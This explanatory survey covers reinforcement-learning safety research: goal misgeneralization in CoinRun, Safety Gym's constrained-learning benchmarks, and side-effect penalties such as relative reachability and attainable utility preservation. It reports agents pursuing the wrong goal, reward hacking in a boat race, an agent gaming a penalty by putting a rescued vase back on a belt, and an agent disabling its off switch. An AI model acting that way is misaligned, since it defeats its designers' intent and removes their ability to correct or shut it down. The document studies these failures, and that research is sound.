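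John Schulman co-wrote all three benchmark papers and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but none of the three cites the 2016 agenda. They describe their subject as generalization, overfitting and transfer. In Innovators Under 35's *John Schulman* (2018), Schulman likewise recommends Sonic as a test of how well algorithms transfer skills to new situations. CoinRun and Procgen are better described as tools that safety researchers could use than as safety research.

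### Inside a CoinRun agent

OpenAI researchers were among the first to use CoinRun this way. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied how a trained agent makes its decisions, in order to understand how such systems might fail. Jacob Hilton had co-written the Procgen paper, and Chris Olah, the other lead author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", guided the research.

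Their agent failed on only about 1 level in 200. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the picture raises or lowers the critic's prediction, to find parts of the network that responded to coins, saws and monsters. Attribution also explained some errors. At one point the critic's prediction of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network had misclassified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

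To check their interpretation, the researchers removed the network's response to saws. Collisions with saws then ended 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%, and other failures hardly changed. But when they kept the original network and made the saws invisible, collisions with saws ended 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

Agents trained on more levels were also easier to understand. Two researchers judged whether features of each network made sense. On average, they accepted about 20% of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. These judgements were rough, and for one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features while the other accepted 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues suspected that varied training produces understandable features, but called the idea "highly unproven".

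They also noticed that every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a critic can predict success equally well from either one.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), none of whom worked at OpenAI, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, which have the coin at the end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

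The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over chasms, so they had kept their skills. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or falling into a chasm. A capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because its skills let it reach states that an incompetent agent never would.

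Goal misgeneralization also differs from the reward hacking in the boat race, where the boat scored highly because its reward was wrong. In CoinRun, agents that ran past the coin scored badly under a correct reward.

These agents generalized well by the standard of the original benchmark, which tests for overfitting. Training on 100,000 levels makes $J_{\text{train}} - J_{p_0}$ very small, so almost all of the drop in performance came from the distributional shift introduced by moving one object.

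To examine what the agents were pursuing, the researchers then compared the critic's predictions for 950 images with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that coins raised the critic's prediction, but the two studies used different versions of the game and different networks.

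They also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its prediction was highest just before it, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there. But the actor had learned to move right, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The critic may be an unreliable warning signal, because it gave its highest value estimates at the wall, which the agent often reached after missing the coin. This is the kind of silent failure that Amodei and colleagues had feared.

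### Variety of the right kind

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues had less success with a Procgen maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

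Both remedies require the designer to know which feature might mislead the agent. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in layout, obstacles and scenery, but the coin was always at the end of the level, and this was the feature that mattered. In 2018 OpenAI had also built CoinRun-Platforms, a game with scattered coins, but it scattered them in both the training and the test levels, so testing on it couldn't reveal the problem.

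### Objections to the coin experiment

Every training level fitted "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally well, so the agent had no way to tell which goal the designers meant. This ambiguity is a problem because designers know what they mean and can easily overlook that the levels fit another goal too. One can still argue that the agent made no mistake, and Langosco and colleagues partly accept this. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, and they call this misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

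A more serious objection is that an agent that runs right may have only a habit, not a goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. They compare how likely an agent's path, $\tau$, would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following fixed reactions to what it sees. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average,

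$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability that a goal was involved for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. But these paths were generated by simple rules, not trained agents, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agents had a goal.

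The size of the effect is also easy to exaggerate, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The ordinary agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59.1% might think the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

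### Newer work on misgeneralized goals

The moved coin has become a standard example of how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain this problem.

One newer remedy is to change what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises average performance, so rare levels hardly affect the result. Suppose an agent gets 1 point per coin, and the coin is at the end in 999 of 1,000 training levels and elsewhere in one. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.999, while one that looks for the coin averages 1. This difference may be too small to affect what the agent learns.

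*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising regret in the worst level instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible performance in a level $\theta$ and the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. In the example, the agent that runs to the end has a worst-case regret of 1, and the agent that looks for the coin has a regret of 0. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training nearly maximizes average performance, but not when it nearly minimizes worst-case regret.

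In grid worlds, agents trained with domain randomization learned wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the best policy. These methods still depend on the level generator. If the generator never moves the coin, an agent that runs to the end has no regret on any level.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue, rather than to prevent wrong goals. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, and tests each agent in over 250 environments outside its training distribution.

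## Safety Gym and safe exploration

An agent learning to play CoinRun can run into saws thousands of times and waste only computing time, but nobody would let a factory robot make that many mistakes while it learned its job. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots train among things they shouldn't touch and researchers count how often the robots touch them. Three and a half years earlier, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed a suite of environments with pitfalls for unwary agents. Safety Gym was OpenAI's most direct response to any of the paper's proposals.

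In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected safe exploration to become more pressing. They thought developers would increasingly train agents in the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. OpenAI's robotics team was taking the opposite approach, and weeks earlier had published results from its Rubik's Cube hand, which was trained entirely in simulation.

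### Robots among vases and gremlins

Each environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered arena. Point slides on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to move. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as navigate. The robot's task is to reach a marked circle, press whichever button lights up, or push a box into a circle. After each success, a new target appears.

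Five kinds of things can get in the way.

| Element | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Circles on the ground that the robot can drive through | Entering one |
| Vases | Small blocks that stand for fragile objects | Touching or moving one |
| Pillars | Rigid obstacles fixed in place | Touching one |
| Buttons | The buttons that aren't lit | Pressing one |
| Gremlins | Objects that move around quickly | Touching one |

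Safety Gym has 18 environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter. Another nine have no dangers, so researchers can check whether an agent can do the task at all. The robot's simulated lidar detects each kind of object separately. The robot can therefore detect hazards from the first step, but it must learn to avoid them.

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues took this idea from CoinRun and cited distributional shift as a reason for it. But they didn't set layouts aside for testing, so their results can't show how an agent behaves in a kind of arena it hasn't trained in.

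### Keeping reward and cost apart

At every time step the environment reports two numbers. The reward $r_t$ measures progress on the task. The cost $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 if it isn't. Ray and colleagues proposed that the whole field adopt constrained reinforcement learning, which treats these numbers differently:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

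The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$. In the experiments, episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was 25, so an agent could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Users of Safety Gym choose the limit themselves.

The usual alternative to constrained reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), compares the two using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly because its earnings exceed the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

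### A price that moves

The standard way to do this is the Lagrangian method, named after a technique for optimising under constraints. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, so $\lambda$ is the price of one unsafe step. After each round of training, the system compares the agent's average cost, $J_C$, with the limit and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

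The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never below zero.

Suppose a robot has three ways to behave, with invented numbers. Driving recklessly earns 25 points per episode and costs 60 unsafe steps. Driving carefully earns 15 points and costs 20 unsafe steps. Standing still earns nothing and costs nothing. A designer who fixes the price at 0.1 gets a reckless robot, because

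$$25 - 0.1 \times 60 = 19 \quad \text{beats} \quad 15 - 0.1 \times 20 = 13.$$

If the designer sets the penalty weight at 1, the robot stands still, because careful driving would then be worth $15 - 20 = -5$. Only a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 produces careful driving, and the designer cannot know that range before training.

The Lagrangian method can start at 0.1 and find the range itself. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a limit of 25, one round of reckless driving changes the price to

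$$0.1 + 0.005 \times (60 - 25) = 0.275.$$

Careful driving is now worth 9.5 and reckless driving 8.5, so the robot slows down.

Careful driving has a cost of 20, which is under the limit, so each careful round then lowers the penalty weight by 0.025. After three careful rounds the weight is 0.2, and reckless driving becomes the better choice again. If the robot always switched immediately to whichever style scored better after the penalty, it would settle into a cycle of one reckless round for every seven careful ones, with an average cost of exactly 25. Real agents change more gradually, but the example shows why a method that meets its limit in the long run can exceed it repeatedly along the way.

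### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam had already worked on this weakness as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues sought an algorithm that would respect the limit throughout training, and cited the 2016 paper on the need for safe exploration.

Before each update, their algorithm, CPO, estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. The policy must stay close because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. CPO doesn't carry a penalty weight over from one update to the next. If the agent is already so far over the limit that no permitted change would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can.

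Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one exact update of this kind can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by KL divergence, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action would change the old policy's expected future cost.

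The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. With illustrative but typical values of $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues knew that theory alone wouldn't keep the agent within the limit. As a safety margin, they trained a network to predict when the agent was about to enter an unsafe state and added a cost for that risk in advance.

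One task in the 2017 experiments rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but required them to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every case, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than the method could raise the penalty. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit, but they could earn much less reward.

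Fixed penalties did worst, much as the example of the invented robot would lead one to expect. The four-legged robot incurred enormous costs with a penalty of 1, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

### The result that reversed

Two years later, Safety Gym gave the opposite ranking. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and an older relative, TRPO, both of which ignored costs. They also tested CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The next table gives averages over all 18 environments, as percentages of PPO's results. The middle column shows how far the trained agent's cost exceeded the limit, and the last shows how often the agent acted unsafely over all of training.

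| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |

If PPO had been unsafe for 125 steps per episode, 100 more than the limit of 25, a score of 59% would mean 84 unsafe steps, or 59 over the limit. CPO failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian agents roughly met it. OpenAI called them "surprisingly better than CPO", even though Achiam had invented CPO.

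Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They didn't explain why such errors hurt CPO more. The Lagrangian method probably benefits from carrying its penalty over from one update to the next, which also makes it oscillate. If the agent keeps exceeding the limit, for whatever reason, the penalty keeps rising until the agent's behavior changes. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so if its estimates are consistently wrong in the same direction, nothing builds up to correct them.

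The comparison wasn't quite fair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicted unsafe states. But CPO had nearly met its limits without that network in 2017, so the omission is unlikely to fully explain its results here. Ray and colleagues also tuned each family of algorithms by hand, ran each algorithm only three times per environment, and warned that better tuning might improve any of them.

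The Lagrangian agents gave up much of their reward for safety, earning only 13% to 15% of PPO's reward in the more cluttered environments. With Doggo, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned nothing and the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 5%, although Doggo had learned to walk and do its tasks under ordinary PPO. CPO got Doggo moving, but exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

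Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke the limit below any that kept it. Under this rule, a Doggo that lay down in a safe corner would outrank one trained with CPO. The rule is defensible for a machine that could hurt someone, but it means that a robot nobody would want can satisfy the constraint. The Point results are more encouraging. The Lagrangian version of TRPO earned 57% of PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by only about 1% as much as PPO did.

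### How safe the exploration was

Unlike most benchmarks, Safety Gym measures safety during training, as any test of safe exploration must. It uses the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. An agent that averaged exactly the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode throughout training would have a cost rate of $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$.

The rate sounds small until one multiplies it out. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so the unsafe steps of a perfectly compliant agent would number

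$$0.025 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.025 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}500{,}000.$$

The training would not be considered safe if each of these steps represented a collision with a person. The benchmark measures violations and scores algorithms better for reducing them, but its target was not zero violations.

Agents that start with a random network and no other information couldn't have reached zero either, because they learn that a hazard is bad only by entering one. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that common algorithms of this type, which discard their experience after learning from it, "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. They thought agents that remember past events or can predict the results of their actions might do better, but tested neither. OpenAI's example of the goal was a car that learns to avoid accidents "without actually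 having to experience them", but none of the five algorithms could learn that way.

The dangers are also much milder than the catastrophes that the 2016 paper discussed. A robot that rams a pillar carries on with the episode, and brushing against a vase counts as much as hitting a gremlin. Apart from pressing the wrong buttons, every danger in Safety Gym involves bumping into something or driving into a forbidden area, so it lacks the abstract catastrophes that the paper proposed including.

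The limit also applies to an average. Twenty-four clean episodes followed by one with 625 unsafe steps satisfy it exactly. Ray and colleagues pointed out that constrained reinforcement learning can express stricter demands. One is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad episode:

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big) \le p$$

Another formulation applies a separate limit in every state. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the average in its experiments and combines all the dangers into one constraint. It also acknowledges that the cost rate can't distinguish a steady agent from one that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour, and that averaging over a long training run can hide a terrible start.

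Finally, the designers have to list the dangers, and any harm they leave out carries no penalty. In the easier goal-reaching environments, for example, the robot can hit the single vase without being penalized.

### Why constraints, and why not

Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym partly to argue for specifying safety as a limit on cost rather than a penalty. They drew on engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from conditions that lead to harm. Such requirements usually have a point beyond which the system doesn't become usefully safer. A limit expresses that point directly, whereas a penalty gives the agent a reason to keep reducing the cost however low it already is.

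Ray and colleagues also expected constraints to carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This is plausible, and Safety Gym would have been a good place to test it. They suggested one experiment that keeps the task and changes the dangers, and another that keeps the dangers and changes the task. They ran neither, although the first needed only the existing environments.

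Some safety researchers doubted that constraints help with the central problem of getting agents to do what people intend. They argued that designers who make mistakes in reward functions will also make mistakes in cost functions, so constrained reinforcement learning just moves the problem from one to the other. The CoastRunners boat race supports their objection. If OpenAI had limited the number of collisions, the boat would have had to circle the lagoon more carefully, but it would still have scored more by hitting targets than by racing.

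Ray and colleagues replied that people's judgements can supply costs as well as rewards, so constraints are compatible with methods like learning from comparisons. They conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn. This is a fair answer to the charge of incompatibility, but it doesn't address the objection that a wrong cost function is as dangerous as a wrong reward function. Safety Gym couldn't settle that objection because its cost functions were correct by definition.

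Agents can earn more reward by using all the unsafe steps a limit allows, and in 2017 CPO kept simple robots almost exactly at the limit for this reason. A designer who wants no unsafe steps can set the limit to zero, but then the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for unsafe steps, can never fall, because it falls only when the agent takes fewer unsafe steps than the limit. A few accidents early in training could leave the multiplier so high that the agent does nothing. Choosing a limit is still easier than choosing a fixed penalty, because a person can tell what a limit of 25 unsafe steps allows but not what a penalty of 0.4 would.

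### After 2019

Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), collects this research and presents it as a single line of work. CPO came first, Safety Gym exposed its limits, and Achiam then worked on improving the Lagrangian method that had outperformed CPO. Achiam also thanks Ray and three others for their work together on OpenAI's Safe Exploration team, so OpenAI had a small group working on this problem, at least for a time.

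The improvement, called PID Lagrangian methods, borrows from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The ordinary Lagrangian price depends on the accumulated error, meaning the sum of all past amounts by which the agent was over or under the limit. This is why it reacts late and then overshoots. The new price also responds to the current error, $e = J_C - d$, and to how quickly the cost is rising:

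$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta J_C\Big)$$

$K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are fixed weights, and $\Delta J_C$ is the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. In the earlier example, where the robot suddenly goes from 20 unsafe steps to 60, the ordinary method with a rate of 0.005 raises the penalty coefficient by 0.175. With $K_P = 0.01$, the current error immediately adds another 0.35, which disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. Achiam reports that the change made training in Safety Gym significantly more stable.

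In the thesis, Achiam considered Safety Gym useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system aimed at deployment". The benchmark's dangers are crude versions of those in robotics and don't represent those in other fields. Achiam wrote that even the best constrained algorithm won't make a question-answering system give correct medical advice unless someone has assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers. In the 2019 announcement, by contrast, OpenAI hoped that measures of safety might contribute to government standards.

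OpenAI stopped developing the software. SourcePulse's *safety-gym*, an entry in a directory of code projects, listed it as archived about six years after its release. Other groups took over the approach. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, builds on Safety Gym and on Spinning Up, teaching materials that Achiam wrote at OpenAI. The closest replacement is Safety-Gymnasium, which researchers at Peking University released in 2023 with updated versions of the same robots and tasks.

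Violations during training remain a problem in the newer software. The documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from the same university, compares how the algorithms behave while learning. CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO earn the highest rewards, but their violations fluctuate considerably, especially the Lagrangian agent's.

In 2023 Peking University researchers also applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models with Safe RLHF, in which people judge separately how helpful and how harmful a model's answers are. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, another learns a harm score from the harmfulness judgements, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two. Ray and colleagues had recommended combining constraints with human preferences in this way. The method makes the trained model's answers less harmful, but the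 model still has to produce harmful answers during training for people to rate as harmful.

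## Side effects, the problem without a project

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines a side effect as harm that the designers forgot to list. Safety Gym had vases, but it didn't test for side effects in this sense, because its designers had decided in advance that touching a vase was unsafe. OpenAI published almost nothing on the problem between 2016 and 2019, and the one paper that partly counts was a Berkeley project.

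### OpenAI's record

None of the safety team's papers on learned rewards, amplification, debate or language models set out to prevent side effects that nobody had listed in advance. Neither did Universe, the robotics papers or the game benchmarks. Amodei's 2017 slides listed the problem first but included no video of it. Safety Gym came closest, almost by accident, because some of its easier environments contained a vase that agents weren't penalised for hitting. Counting those collisions would have tested the problem described in the 2016 paper.

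Short projects on side effects are harder to rule out. OpenAI's account of its six fellows from summer 2018 includes Sam McCandlish's work on the trade-off between experience and training time, and Yilun Du's work on models that generate images. Neither concerns side effects, but another fellow or an intern could have done a small project on them without publishing a paper.

The exception is *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a method for reducing both side effects and reward hacking. All five authors were at Berkeley. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, but the paper wasn't an OpenAI project, and OpenAI isn't among the five funders named in the acknowledgements.

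In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight in. Inverse reward design treats the reward she wrote, $\tilde w$, as evidence about the reward she wants, $w^*$, given the training map $\tilde M$:

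$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

The training map has no lava, so a reward that punishes entering lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour there. The reward Alice wrote is therefore no evidence of how she wants the robot to treat lava. The robot considers many possible rewards and picks a route that does well under the worst of them, which steers it away from lava. In the experiments, it entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when it saw raw sensor readings instead of terrain labels.

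Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. More seriously, the method protects only against things missing from training. If Alice's training map had included a vase and she had forgotten about it, the robot would have inferred from her silence that she didn't mind broken vases.

### Why penalising change is hard

The more general idea is to penalise change itself, so that nobody has to think of the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward as

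$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a strict limit because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds gained by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for the vase.

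Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a kitchen. A vase stands on the shortest route, and the robot loses 1 point for the extra time it takes to go around it. Someone is about to eat a sandwich, and the robot could stop them but would lose 1 more point. It also loses 3 points for each object, apart from the box, that ends up different from the baseline.

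| Plan | No penalty | Compared with the start | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Go around the vase | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Go around and protect the sandwich | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. If the penalty measures changes from the kitchen's starting state, the robot's best plan is to spare the vase and stop the person from eating lunch, because an eaten sandwich counts as a change. If the penalty instead compares the kitchen with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, the robot spares the vase and lets the person eat, since the person would have eaten the sandwich anyway.

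That answer still depends on how the robot describes the kitchen. If the description records where the vase is but not whether it is whole, smashing it where it stands counts as no change, and the short route again scores higher, 10 points to 9. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as constant or as constantly changing. They also warned that "doing nothing" can be hard to define, because suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is not passive.

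"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent's control over its surroundings, but the standard measure of control does not reflect how large the agent's effects could be. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of control. Such a penalty could even reward an agent for destroying a vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

### Relative reachability

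DeepMind's Krakovna and colleagues found a further problem with the do-nothing baseline, which they called offsetting. In one of their grid worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

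A stepwise baseline removes the incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase. To catch delayed damage, such as from putting a vase on the belt, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more.

The other choice is how to measure deviation. One could ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but an agent that has broken one vase already can't, so breaking a hundred costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all $N$ states of the world, $y_1$ to $y_N$:

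$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; y_i) - R(s; y_i)\big)$$

$R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can't get from $x$ to $y$. In the discounted version, it is between 0 and 1 if the trip takes time. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box somewhere the agent can retrieve it.

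The next table shows how agents behaved with the discounted version of this measure.

| Grid world | No penalty | Starting state | Doing nothing all episode | Doing nothing for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt, about to reach a diner | Usually leaves it | Takes it off the belt | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase on a belt | Saves it | Saves it | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves it |
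| Box in the way | Pushes it into a corner | Pushes it aside | Pushes it aside | Pushes it aside |

Only the box world needed a penalty. In the other two, an agent without a penalty behaved well or mostly well, and a badly chosen baseline caused the harm.

Even the stepwise version is less sensitive to the amount of damage than it sounds. In a room with 100 vases, the states could be the possible combinations of whole and broken ones. Breaking one vase would then make half of the states unreachable, so the penalty would be 0.5 if travel time doesn't matter. Breaking ten would raise the penalty to 0.999, and breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, which might help. They also said that the exact calculation wasn't practical beyond grid worlds, because it compares every pair of states.

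### Preserving random goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the factory where it works, so the agent should stay able to pursue whatever the corrected goal turns out to be. Nobody knows that goal yet, but avoiding damage still helps because a broken machine would interfere with many possible goals.

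Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could still expect to collect, with later rewards discounted, after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

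where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Surprisingly, the extra rewards can be random. Each reward assigned arbitrary values to the states of a grid world, with no information about crates or people, and five such rewards were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five tests that Turner and colleagues set, while relative reachability, in its original do-nothing form, passed three.

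Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation performed differently on a test involving an off switch. An agent that disables the switch can reach more states than one that lets people turn it off, and relative reachability penalises only losses. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so its agent left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so attainable utility preservation's random goals may have contributed less to its success than the scores suggest.

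The tests were also very small, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The version that passed every test could simulate its world perfectly. A version without a simulator disabled the off switch, because the shutdown came two steps later and the penalty covered only the next step. The results also depended on the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every other goal unattainable, so the agent got $1 - \lambda$ points for finishing and never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

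*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes another proposal from this period, which defined impact as a change in people's ability to get what they want. This fits the vase example better than counting states does, but it depends on knowing what people want, and a general penalty was appealing because nobody would have to specify that.

### SafeLife

In December 2019, shortly after Safety Gym, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) released a larger test, *SafeLife 1.0*. They built it at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The agent earns points for removing red cells or for building patterns in marked places. Fragile green patterns lie nearby, but the reward doesn't depend on them. A program generates the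 levels, much like the random obstacle courses proposed in the 2016 agenda.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for CoinRun, and tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The next table shows the results for the task of removing red cells. Task and damage scores run from 0 to 1. Some levels also had yellow cells that spread at random, for which a damage score of about 0.1 is only measurement noise.

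| Penalty per cell | Task, still levels | Green damage, still levels | Task, random levels | Green damage, random levels | Yellow damage, random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

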